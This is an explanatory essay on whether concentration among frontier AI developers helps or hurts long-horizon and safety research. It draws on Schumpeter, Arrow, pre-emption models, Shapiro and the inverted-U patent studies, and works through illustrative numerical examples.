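# Whether Market Concentration Favors Long-Horizon and Safety Research

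## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI safety research is meant to reduce the chance or size of harm from AI systems, including harm to people who never bought or used them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do much of this research while competing with one another for customers, staff and computing power. Whether that competition helps or hurts the research is a new case of an old dispute in economics, associated with Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow, over whether dominant or competing firms invest more in innovation.

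One side holds that only a firm with secure profits can afford slow safety work, because a company at risk of failing cannot pay people to study a problem that may not matter for ten years, or hold a product back while they study it. The investor Peter Thiel makes a general version of this argument in a passage quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex. He says a monopoly such as Google does not have to worry about competitors, so it has more room to care about its workers, its products and its effect on the world. The other side holds that a firm protected from competition neglects whatever threatens its position.

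The history of AT&T, which held a regulated monopoly on US telephone service until its breakup in 1984, gives some support to both. Riordan (2010) recounts in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that a few pennies of every dollar Americans paid for toll calls went to research and development at Bell Labs, the company's research arm, and at its manufacturing subsidiary. Because this money was assured, managers could back projects that might not pay off for decades, if ever. They encouraged the physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain to do basic research on semiconductor surfaces, which led to the transistor in 1947. After the breakup, research that would not pay off within several years became hard to justify.

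Bell Labs also had a working answering machine in 1934. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*, AT&T waited another 17 years to offer one to customers; an executive had written in 1930 that such a device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone." The historian Butler (2010), replying to Riordan under the same title, found that such delays were frequent. In the 1950s an AT&T product stayed on the market for about 20 years. By 1996 competition had cut that to about six months, though the innovations had become more incremental. So as a monopoly, AT&T was good at paying for research but slow to use it. That delay matters a great deal for safety, because a safety method protects nobody until it is used. Reasoning from Bell Labs to AI is also difficult because AT&T's income was secure. Regulators let it build what MIT Technology Review's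 *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* calls a "research tax" into every call, and an AI company with a large market share has no such guarantee.

### Concentration, market power and rent

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the sales of frontier models, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, out of a maximum of 10,000 for a single seller. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If the two smallest developers merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

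The result depends heavily on which models the market includes. If a wider market also includes fifty small sellers of cheaper, less capable models, each with a 1 percent share, and the four large developers split the other half in the same proportions as before, their shares become 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The index then falls to 800, which counts as unconcentrated. The example is invented, but it illustrates a real problem, since Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected a tendency toward monopoly among the most capable models and intense competition among the rest.

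Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the cost of supplying one more unit without losing its customers. In *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, Syverson (2019) uses two standard models to show that concentration is an unreliable guide to market power.

In the Cournot model, firms selling the same good choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. The average margin, as a fraction of the price, equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With an HHI of 0.30 and an elasticity of 2, the average margin is 15 percent. So a more concentrated market has higher margins, which is what most people have in mind when they say concentration protects profits.

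The other model has firms with different costs selling products that differ somewhat. When buyers become more willing to switch, high-cost firms fail, low-cost firms pick up their sales, and the market becomes more concentrated while the average margin shrinks. In Syverson's formulas, the margin is proportional to the cube root of a parameter that falls as products become easier to substitute, so cutting that parameter to one eighth halves the margin. The average operating profit of the surviving firms doubles because each sells so much more. But a firm deciding whether to enter still expects only enough profit to cover its entry cost, because its chance of surviving halves. Fierce competition caused the concentration in this model, but someone looking only at the HHI could mistake it for a sign of weak competition.

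A market can have few sellers and still be highly competitive, and frontier AI may be such a market. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience that the contest among the AI labs was "probably the most ferocious competitive environment" there had ever been (McDowell 2026). He is a participant, so he is not a neutral judge of how intense the competition is.

A firm with market power may still have no money to spare. Rent is profit above what is needed to keep a firm in the market. In AI, rent can be much smaller than the margin over running costs, because training a model costs a great deal and running it for one more customer costs little. For example, a developer with sales of $10 billion might spend $4 billion running its models and $5 billion training the next one, without which its customers would leave. Its margin over running costs would be 60 percent of sales.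 But if its investors require a return of $0.7 billion, its rent is $0.3 billion, and that is the most it could spend on work with no foreseeable payoff without risking its place in the market.

How long the rent lasts depends on contestability, meaning how easily a new or trailing firm could take the leader's customers. Long-distance calling in North America looked like a natural monopoly until, as American Heritage describes, microwave transmission let newcomers compete with AT&T without duplicating its network. The contestability of frontier AI was disputed early on. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a significant barrier to competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, pointing to the cost of training and the scarcity of data, talent and computing power.

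R&D intensity, which appears throughout the evidence, is research and development spending divided by sales. If the developer above books its whole $5 billion of training as R&D, its intensity is 50 percent, even though none of that spending is long-horizon research. The ratio also rises when sales fall and R&D spending stays the same. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on goals for computing research, guesses that only about a tenth of the information-technology industry's R&D was pure long-term research and that most of the rest went to improving existing products.

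### Long-horizon research and the kinds of safety research

Long-horizon research is research whose payoff, if any, is expected years later and is hard to predict. *The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023) argues that such work is difficult in competitive markets because the returns are uncertain, and gives this as one reason why governments still do so much of it themselves. (A dominant firm is thus only one possible answer to the problem.)

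Long-horizon research and safety research overlap but are not the same. Developing the transistor was long-horizon research that had nothing to do with safety. Fixing a flaw that lets users talk a chatbot out of its restrictions is safety work, but may take only a week. Interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model's internal workings produce its answers, is both safety research and long-horizon research, since *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judges the current techniques unreliable. Evidence that monopolies fund long-horizon research is therefore only weak evidence that they fund safety research, which has to be shown separately.

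Safety research itself needs dividing by who gains from it, because market structure may affect each part differently.

Some safety work makes a product sell better. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice loses reputation and money, so it will pay for a more careful one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this case with one company supplying a model to several competing firms. Here competition can increase safety spending. With unit costs of 0.5, fairly close products (a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a market of 1,000 consumers, Tsoy's profit formula gives two similar firms about 31.9 each. If one cuts its costs by a tenth through safer operation, its profit rises by 11.5 and its rival's falls by 4.1. That firm would pay up to 11.5 for an improvement worth 7.4 to the two together, because part of its gain comes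 from taking its rival's customers. The company supplying the model may invest too little, since its fees do not capture the full value of its safety work to the firms. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, and it would be a mistake to apply the result to those risks.

Other research protects people who are not the developer's customers. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim usually cannot pressure the developer by refusing to buy from it. Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning a cost of a firm's action that falls on others. Bengio and colleagues note that private firms have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Neither competition for customers nor monopoly by itself fixes this. Something else, such as a court, a regulator or public anger, has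 to make the firm bear the cost.

Any rival can use some findings, such as a published method for testing whether a model conceals what it is able to do. A firm's incentive to fund this work depends on appropriability, the share of an innovation's benefit that the firm paying for it can keep, which here rises with market share. Suppose a test costs $60 million to develop and would save the whole industry $100 million, spread in proportion to sales. A developer with 40 percent of the market would gain $40 million and leave the test undeveloped, while one with 70 percent would gain $70 million and develop it. A smaller developer might instead keep its method secret to gain an edge, but then the method would protect only its own users. Hassabis told Semafor's Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure already prevents labs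 from sharing some research as openly as they once did.

A single project can fit all of these descriptions. For example, a technique that stops a model from helping with a cyberattack may reassure business customers, protect the people the attack would have harmed and, once published, help every other lab.

### The claim in four premises

The case for concentration is usually made in one breath, but it joins four separate premises, and different evidence would count against each.

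1. **Concentration secures profits.** With fewer developers, each can hold its price above its cost and expect to go on doing so. Evidence against this would be a market with few sellers in which prices fall fast, customers switch often, or the leaders depend on outside investors to pay for their next model. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) gives some reason for doubt: it describes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers, as still scrambling for the kind of funding that DeepMind gets from a cash-rich parent.

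2. **Secure profits fund long-horizon research.** DeepMind is the natural example, since by Albergotti's account it worked for years without pressure to add to Google's profits. Its security came largely from Google's advertising business, though, and not from any dominance in AI. The premise would be in trouble if firms with large, stable rents paid them out to shareholders or put them into the next product, or if firms without such rents did as much long-horizon research for their size.

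3. **A dominant firm counts more of the harm, and so directs money to safety.** Vipra and Korinek allow that concentration may lead producers to internalize more of the risk, that is, to bear more of its cost themselves. A developer with most of the market would suffer most from a collapse of public trust in AI. But a firm with the entire market can still ignore harm to a stranger if nobody makes it pay, and Vipra and Korinek also warn that large firms may gain influence over the regulators who could make it pay. Two findings would tell against the premise: that developers' safety spending does not rise with their market share, or that it rises only for product safety and leaves outsiders where they were.

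4. **Fewer rivals means less haste.** Hassabis describes the labs as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each would prefer that all take more time but gains by releasing first. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study a formal version in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. What would count against the premise is evidence that two close rivals cut testing as short as five do, or that a leader keeps hurrying after its competitors have fallen behind. The relevant rivals may also lie outside the market: a company with no domestic competitor could still be racing a foreign one. And belief may be enough to cause haste, since, as AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* observes, developers who merely think they are in a race may speed up.

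The premises can fail separately. If profits are secure and do pay for research, but the dominant firm ignores harm to outsiders, the money may buy more powerful models sooner. Vipra and Korinek warn that a few firms earning monopoly rents would have more to spend on new capabilities than many firms with thin profits, and that greater capabilities may bring greater risks. Concentration would then make matters worse because the first two premises were true. A common rule, meaning a speed limit or safety standard that binds every developer equally, could in principle slow development in a crowded market without giving any firm a secure profit.

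## Why a monopolist may invest less, or more, than a challenger

The second premise of the case for concentration is that secure profits fund long-horizon research. Schumpeter's defence of large firms is mostly that they have the means to pay for research. Arrow replied that a firm with secure profits may still have little to gain from the results.

### Schumpeter's case for large firms

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and new methods, which threaten a firm's existence and not just its profit margins. He called this process creative destruction. He therefore disagreed with economists of the 1930s, who tended to judge a market by how close it came to perfect competition, in which many small firms sell the same good and none can influence its price. When he looked at the goods that had progressed most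 conspicuously, he traced the progress to large firms and seldom to small competing ones.

Schumpeter compared long-term investment during technological change to shooting at a target that moves jerkily. He argued that a firm will take this risk only if something protects it, such as a patent, a secret process, a long contract or a period of high prices. If anyone could enter a new field at once, nobody would pay to open it. He also thought that large firms had better access to finance and put more of an industry under its abler managers. In his view, being the only seller was valuable more for the room it gave for long-range planning than for the chance to overcharge. This is about as close as the classic literature comes to claiming that a dominant AI developer could afford slow safety research.

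One of his examples was the Aluminum Company of America. Between 1890 and 1929 the price of its basic product fell by about 88 percent, while output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. He said that anyone who called the company a harmful monopoly was assuming that many competitors would have cut costs just as well. That is a fair point, but a single firm's record also cannot show that competitors would have done worse.

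Schumpeter was defending a firm that has money and is afraid of losing it, not one that nobody could dislodge. He thought that, outside public utilities, a single seller could keep its place for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist, and that "a monopoly position is in general no cushion to sleep on." AT&T had a regulated income, so it is a poor example of his argument, although people often use it as one.

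### Arrow's reply

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, accepted part of this. Research is risky, and nobody will sell a firm insurance against failure, because an insured firm would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow called this an imperfect solution. He then asked whether a monopolist or a firm in a competitive market gains more from a given invention.

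Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, so nobody buys at a price of 100 and each price cut of 1 adds one unit of sales. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an innovation would cut this to 50.

A monopolist with a unit cost of 60 does best by selling 20 units at a price of 80, which earns it 20 × 20 = 400. With a unit cost of 50, it sells 25 units at 75 and earns 25 × 25 = 625. The innovation is therefore worth 225 to the monopolist.

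In a competitive market, rivalry has already pushed the price down to 60, and no firm earns any rent. The only firm with the innovation would like to charge 75, but its rivals will sell at 60. So it charges just under 60, takes the whole market of 40 units and earns 10 × 40 = 400. (In Arrow's version, an inventor earns the same amount by licensing the method to the industry for a royalty of 10 a unit.) A research project costing 300 would therefore go ahead in the competitive market but not under the monopoly.

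The monopolist ends up with more profit than the challenger, 625 against 400, but it was already earning 400 before the innovation. This is called the replacement effect because the innovation partly replaces the monopolist's existing profit.

Arrow showed that the result holds for a cost reduction of any size. If the innovation cut the cost to 10, its owner's best price would be 55, below the rivals' cost of 60, so the rivals would no longer constrain that price. Economists call such an innovation drastic. Its owner earns 2,025 in either market, but the monopolist gains only 1,625 because it was already earning 400. The gap between the challenger's gain and the monopolist's therefore grows from 175 to 400, the largest it can be. Relative to the challenger's gain, however, the gap shrinks, and the monopolist now gains 80 percent as much as the challenger, up from 56 percent. This does not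 fit well with the popular view that a monopolist refines its product and ignores breakthroughs.

Even the competitive market rewards innovation too little by Arrow's standard. If everyone could use the original innovation freely and the price fell to 50, buyers would gain 450, more than the 400 the challenger earns.

Two of Arrow's assumptions matter for AI. First, he assumed that no newcomer can challenge the monopolist, whatever the newcomer invents. He counted a temporary monopoly open to innovating newcomers as closer to competition, so his proof does not cover a developer that leads today but could lose its customers next year. Second, he set aside copying when he compared the two markets. The only reason he saw to expect more invention from a monopolist was that it might keep more of an invention's value. In the example, the monopolist has more to gain if copying leaves the challenger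 with less than 56 percent of its 400. *Competition, innovation incentives and the ex ante conservation of capital* (Ruble, 2017), a preliminary paper, reaches a related result for firms that can choose when to innovate. It finds that with even a small chance of imitation, a monopolist may value a sufficiently pioneering idea more than a competitive firm does. Copying is a serious qualification to Arrow's result for safety research, because safety methods spread easily through publication and through staff who change employers.

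### When a rival can get the innovation

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) also starts with a monopolist but lets an entrant compete for the same innovation. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) explains why this can reverse Arrow's result. An incumbent that gets the innovation remains a monopolist, while an entrant that gets it must share the market or at least compete for it. Competition reduces total profit, so the incumbent will pay more to prevent entry than the entrant will pay to enter.

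In the running example, suppose the exclusive right to produce at a cost of 50 is auctioned, and the entrant cannot come in without it. If the entrant wins, it charges just under 60, earns 400 and leaves the incumbent with nothing. If the incumbent wins, it earns 625. The incumbent will therefore bid up to 625 and the entrant only up to 400, which is known as the pre-emption effect.

| Firm | Profit without the innovation | Profit with it | Gain |
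|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist that nobody can challenge | 400 | 625 | 225 |
| Firm in a competitive market | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Entrant facing a monopolist | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Monopolist whose rival gets the innovation if it does not | 0 | 625 | 625 |

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests and what it earns if it does not. The monopolist's costs, customers and profit with the innovation are the same in the top and bottom rows, so its incentive differs only because of what it earns if it does not invest. In Arrow's model, nobody else can innovate, so the monopolist keeps 400 if it does nothing. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the monopolist earns nothing if it does not invest, because another firm will innovate instead.

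The reversal also holds if the two firms choose quantities instead of prices, as in the Cournot model. An entrant with a cost of 50 would then earn 400, and the incumbent, still at 60, would earn 100. The incumbent would bid up to 525, which is still more than the entrant would bid. A drastic innovation, however, removes the incumbent's advantage. With a cost of 10, either firm would have the market to itself and earn 2,025, so both would bid the same.

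Most real cases lie between these two models, because a rival may or may not innovate if the monopolist declines to. Suppose the monopolist is certain to succeed if it tries, and an entrant will get the innovation with probability *q* if it doesn't. Declining leaves the monopolist an expected 400 × (1 − *q*), so developing the innovation is worth 225 + 400*q*. This value is Arrow's 225 at *q* = 0 and Gilbert and Newbery's 625 at *q* = 1, and it passes the entrant's 400 when *q* is about 44 percent. On these numbers, a monopolist that expects a one-in-four chance of losing its market still has less to gain from research than the challenger does.

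The pre-emption effect has other limits. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) points out that Gilbert and Newbery's race is deterministic, so even a tiny lead lets the incumbent shut out its rival while still acting as a monopolist. Where discovery depends on luck, the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until a firm succeeds, which gives it a reason not to hasten discovery. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, observed that the result also depends on nobody being able to sell the patent afterwards. If the entrant can sell, winning is worth more to it than 400, because the incumbent would pay up to 625 for the rights. The firm that is better at research then does the research, and the incumbent may buy the result.

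This finding weakens the case for concentration. The monopolist in the bottom row invests heavily because it fears a rival, and the same fear would make it hurry. Without the rival, its gain drops to 225. So nobody can argue both that a dominant developer would invest more in research because of the pre-emption effect and that it would take its time because it has no rivals. For a truly secure firm, the remaining argument is Schumpeter's point that it has the means to pay for slow research, if something other than profit makes it want to.

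### Shapiro's reconciliation

Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible, at least for the purpose of deciding which mergers to allow. Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, puts the reason simply. Arrow was concerned with competition before the innovation, which makes firms eager to escape their present position. Schumpeter was concerned with competition after it, which reduces the prize. (Some models change both at once, which is one way to get a theory in which innovation peaks at a middling level of competition.)

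Shapiro offers three principles in place of the general question of whether competition helps innovation. Contestability is how much profitable business a firm can win or protect by offering customers something better. Appropriability is how much of the benefit the firm keeps once its rivals have responded. Synergies concern a firm's ability to innovate, which often depends on assets that another firm owns. For instance, a small company may have a promising drug but lack the factories and regulatory experience to bring it to market.

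He gives a simple formula for a firm's gain from innovating. If *X* is the quantity it would sell without the innovation, *M* the margin it would earn on each unit, and Δ the change the innovation brings, then

gain = *X*Δ*M* + *M*Δ*X* + Δ*M*Δ*X*.

The first term is the extra margin on existing sales, the second is the old margin on extra sales, and the third is the extra margin on extra sales. For the secure monopolist in the example, this gives 20 × 5 + 20 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 225. The challenger starts with no sales and no margin, so its whole gain comes from the third term, 10 × 40 = 400. The formula also shows why a large firm may have a stronger incentive to invest. If customers rarely switch, an innovation brings few new sales, so the gain comes mostly from the first term, which grows with the size of the firm.

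A merger can weaken the incentive to innovate. Suppose a new product would earn its developer 100, of which 60 would come out of a competitor's profits. If the two firms merge, the 60 only moves from one part of the new firm to another, so the gain from launching the product falls to 40. Shapiro therefore favours a presumption that a merger between two of very few research rivals slows innovation, which the firms could rebut by showing that merging would help them capture more of the value of their innovations or create real synergies.

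He also thinks one part of Schumpeter's argument is weaker today, because a small firm with a profitable idea can now raise venture capital and has less need of a monopolist's reserves. Venture capital is much less likely to fund safety research that nobody expects to sell, so Schumpeter's point about reserves still partly applies there.

### Do incumbents neglect or suppress threatening innovations?

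In theory, an incumbent can be either slower or faster to innovate than an entrant, so the question has to be settled with evidence. AT&T's long delay with the answering machine looks like the replacement effect in a firm that no entrant could threaten. But a single case proves little, because, as Schumpeter noted, a company may also leave a patent unused because the process does not work commercially, or wait because it expects a better version soon.

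Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to separate the motives using the hard disk drive industry between 1981 and 1998, when manufacturers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Firms already selling the older drives adopted the new ones more slowly than entrants did. Igami estimated a model in which each firm weighs the sales it would take from its own older drives, the advantage of moving before its rivals, and the cost of developing the new product. Although the incumbents had strong reasons to pre-empt and lower innovation costs than the entrants, the fear of losing their existing sales explained at least 57 percent of the gap in adoption. This figure depends on the model fairly describing how the firms made decisions, since nobody can observe what they would have done without older drives to protect. The result is still fairly strong evidence for Arrow, because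 the incumbents were slower even though the pre-emption effect was also at work.

An incumbent can also buy a project that threatens it, as Salant's point about selling patents suggests. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that companies that acquired drug projects were less likely to continue developing them if they already had a competing product. The difference was larger where the buyer faced little competition or the patent on its own product had many years left, which is hard to explain if buyers were only dropping weak projects. By a conservative estimate, 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in the sample were made to end a competing project. These were disproportionately just below the size at which antitrust authorities would examine them.

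Shapiro describes a case that shows how hard it is to establish motive. In 2001 Genzyme bought Novazyme, the only other company developing an enzyme treatment for Pompe disease, a rare and often fatal genetic disorder. Novazyme had expected to begin clinical trials by the end of that year. By 2003 Genzyme had postponed them to between 2009 and 2011, while taking its own treatment into trials. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviewed the merger, saw no harm in this. Genzyme said that comparative tests had shown its own enzyme to be the quickest to develop, and the chairman reasoned that the company would still have some incentive to improve on it later. Shapiro replies that every monopolist has some incentive to improve its product, so by that reasoning no merger to monopoly would be a concern. He adds that Novazyme did not need Genzyme's money, because another company,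 Genentech, had offered to fund most of the development.

Genzyme may have been right about the science, and its researchers had doubted Novazyme's approach from the start. But under separate ownership, the two companies could have kept developing both treatments, and patients would not have depended on one company's judgment of a rival to its own product. That advantage seems especially relevant to AI safety, where researchers disagree about which methods will work.

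### Safety results that help an incumbent and results that threaten it

Some safety results complement the product a firm already sells. Suppose 10 of the original cost of 60 came from refunds, legal claims and repairs after failures. A method that prevented the failures would then cut the cost to 50, just like the innovation in the example, and a secure monopolist would pay up to 225 for it. A challenger would pay more, but the monopolist has no reason to suppress the method, and a firm with many loyal customers would use it for everything it sells them.

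Unless somebody makes the firm pay for harm to outsiders, every term in Shapiro's formula is zero for a method that protects only outsiders, so the secure monopolist, the threatened monopolist and the entrant all value the method at nothing.

Learning that its own product is hazardous can lower a firm's profit. Suppose the monopolist's product has a hidden flaw. If outsiders discover it, customers lose trust, demand drops to P = 90 − Q and profit falls from 400 to 225. If the firm finds the flaw first, it must fix it, which adds 5 to the unit cost and leaves a profit of about 306. Even if the search is free, looking for the flaw raises expected profit only when the chance that outsiders will find it is above about 54 percent.

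This chance depends partly on market structure. A rival has a motive to expose a flaw that only the leader's product has, because it can win the leader's customers. A dominant developer faces fewer such rivals. Competition does less to expose a hazard common to every model of a certain kind, since a company that exposed it would frighten its own customers too. The pressure to look for such hazards would have to come from outside the industry, for instance from academic researchers or regulators.

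Pre-emption can do the most damage when the rival design is safer. Suppose an entrant has a design that costs the same 60 to run, that customers regard as equal to the incumbent's, and that is safer only for outsiders. If the two firms competed by choosing quantities, each would earn about 178. The entrant would therefore pay up to 178 to enter, and the incumbent would pay up to 222 to keep earning 400 rather than 178. The incumbent could buy the design and never use it, because using it would add nothing to its profit. If the design also cut costs or reassured customers, the same purchase could instead bring the safer method to everyone the incumbent serves.

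## Why innovation may peak at a middling level of competition

The examples so far have set an established seller against a challenger, but in frontier AI several developers have models of similar ability. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues, 2005) models both situations, and it is now the standard source for the claim that innovation is highest when competition is moderate. The paper tried to reconcile most theories, which predicted that competition would reduce innovation by shrinking the reward, with then-recent studies of real firms, which had found that competition increased innovation.

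### Two firms, level or one step apart

The model has many industries, each with two firms that sell the same good. An innovation lets a firm produce more with each worker and moves it up one technological step. The two firms are either level or one step apart, with a leader and a laggard. The gap never grows wider, because whenever the leader advances again, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none.

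Customers spend a fixed total of 1 on each industry's goods. A leader charges a price equal to the laggard's cost, makes all the sales and earns a profit of π₁, while the laggard earns nothing. Two level firms could each earn half of π₁ by colluding on price, or nothing if they undercut each other down to cost. Δ measures competition and runs from 0.5 (full collusion) to 1 (a price war), and each level firm earns (1 − Δ)π₁. So more competition lowers the profit of level firms but leaves a leader's profit unchanged.

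Each firm chooses a research rate *n*, roughly its chance of innovating in each period. Research costs *n*²/2, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. A laggard can also catch up by copying, at a rate *h*.

If a level firm innovates, its profit rises from (1 − Δ)π₁ to π₁, a gain of Δπ₁. Allowing for the fact that its lead will not last, its best research rate is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h.

Level firms do more research as competition rises, because they have less profit to lose (Arrow's replacement effect is weaker) and just as much to gain by getting ahead of their rival. This is called the escape-competition effect.

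A laggard that innovates only becomes level, and competition makes being level less profitable. Its best research rate is

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀,

which falls as competition rises. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect, though "discouragement effect" describes it better. Even in a price war a laggard does some research, because a firm that has drawn level has a chance of taking the lead.

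Competition also changes how many industries are level. A level industry becomes uneven at the rate 2n₀, since either firm may innovate, and an uneven one becomes level again at the rate n₋₁ + h. In the long run these movements balance, and the average rate of innovation across all industries is

I = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h).

Suppose a leader's profit is 16 percent of its sales (π₁ = 0.16) and the copying rate is 0.2, both invented values. The formulas then give these results.

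| | Low competition (Δ = 0.5) | Middle (Δ = 0.8) | High (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each level firm | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Research rate of a level firm, n₀ | 0.247 | 0.344 | 0.400 |
| Research rate of a laggard, n₋₁ | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.121 |
| Share of industries that are level | 45% | 34% | 29% |
| Average rate of innovation, I | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.458 |

Between low and middle competition, level firms raise their research rate by 39 percent, which outweighs the 27 percent cut by laggards. Average innovation peaks when Δ is about 0.81, so its graph against competition looks like an upside-down U. Beyond the peak, level firms still do more research as competition rises, but one firm soon pulls ahead. By the right-hand column, 71 percent of industries consist of a leader that does no research and a laggard with little reason to catch up.

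In this example the curve is shallow, rising by about 4 percent and then falling by less than 1 percent. Its shape also depends on *h*, the rate at which laggards copy. As competition goes from its lowest level to its highest, the average falls throughout, from 0.436 to 0.404, if *h* is 0.05, and rises throughout, from 0.433 to 0.492, if *h* is 0.3. With these profits, the peak lies between the two extremes only if *h* is between roughly 0.08 and 0.26.

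### The British patent study

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on data from 1973 to 1994 for 311 firms in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per firm in each industry, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, where profit means operating profit less the cost of capital. An industry scores 1 if its firms earn nothing above their costs, and scores in the sample ranged from 0.87 to 0.99.

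After adjusting for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, they found that patents rose with competition up to about 0.95, the median, and then fell. The peak corresponds to a profit margin of about 5 percent. Their estimates imply that an industry at 0.87 would produce about 70 percent fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry at 0.99 about 31 percent fewer. The curve is far more pronounced than the one in the invented example.

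Cause and effect could run the other way, since a successful innovation can raise a firm's margin. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that altered competition in different industries at different times: the Thatcher government's privatizations, the European Single Market, and interventions by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. These changes had little obvious connection with how innovative an industry was, and using them hardly altered the curve. Two other predictions of the model held. Productivity gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were closer in productivity. Measuring innovation by R&D spending instead of patents left a much smaller sample, in which the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

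In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that the study had fitted a quadratic curve, which cannot level off without turning down. He refitted the data with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so that innovation could rise and then flatten. The second line still sloped downward in all 4,000 of his simulations. But in a shorter report on the same work, Gelman stressed that the result depends on assuming one curve for every industry. The data are too sparse to estimate separate curves, and so few observations are at high levels of competition that a couple of industries determine the downward slope. He also doubts that changes in an industry's patents over time accurately measure changes in its innovation.

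Correa (2011), in *Innovation and competition: An unstable relationship*, concluded that the inverted U does not hold in these data. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Correa found that more competition went with more innovation until 1982, when the United States created a special court for patent appeals, but found no relationship afterwards.

### Tests that disagree

Results from the United States are hard to reconcile. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and citation-weighted patents among publicly traded manufacturers. To separate cause from effect, it used changes in exchange rates, which affect how much foreign competition an industry faces. *Competition & Innovation* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014), which covered more than two decades of US manufacturing, found that patents and productivity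 both advanced faster in more competitive industries. This result held under several ways of measuring market power and of allowing for a curved relationship. *Are Markups Too High?* (Cavenaile, Celik and Tian, 2023) found an inverted U in US data.

Hashmi's 2011 working paper of the same title, which covered 7,789 US firms, found that competition increased innovation. Hashmi reconciled this with the hump-shaped relationship found in British data by assuming that firms in US industries were closer together technologically than those in British ones. The published version found a negative relationship, which Hashmi reconciled with the British result by assuming the opposite. In both versions Hashmi reported some support for the assumption in the data. A model that can fit either result by changing one assumption is hard to refute, and it gives little guidance about an industry that nobody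 has yet measured.

Griffith and Van Reenen's survey covers more countries. They list studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the inverted U, and studies from Sweden and Japan that cast doubt on it. A Spanish study found that competition increased innovation and attributed this to the threat of bankruptcy, which gives a laggard a reason to innovate even if catching up would not be very profitable. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", but that on average the relationship between competition and innovation is more positive than negative. Rachel Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so the survey is not an independent assessment, though it does report the contrary results.

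They also describe the evidence from antitrust cases as thin. One study found that innovation rose substantially after the breakup of AT&T. A study of prosecuted US cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating, apparently because the extra profit eased their members' shortage of funds.

Even a well-established hump would not prove that escape and discouragement cause it. *Reconciling the Original Schumpeterian Model with the Observed Inverted-U Relationship* (2018) derives the same shape from a financing problem. When competition is weak and profits are high, untalented people imitate talented innovators to get funding. Lenders cannot tell them apart, so the talented ones cannot borrow enough. Competition drives away some imitators. If this is the true mechanism, how close firms are to one another would matter much less.

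Overall, the studies provide fairly good evidence that very weak competition is bad for innovation, and weaker evidence that fierce competition is too. There is no reliable way to use the level of competition at which innovation peaked in the British data to predict where it would peak in another industry.

### What the curve implies for frontier AI

In the model, the only immediate effect of competition on level firms is to make them do more research. The hump appears only in the average over level and uneven industries. If the leading AI developers are close to level, anything that softened competition between them would at first reduce their research. In the example, going from middle to low competition cuts a level firm's research rate by 28 percent. Softer competition would also keep the firms level longer, which would offset part of the loss. This prediction is evidence against the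 case for concentration, at least if the aim is more research of any kind.

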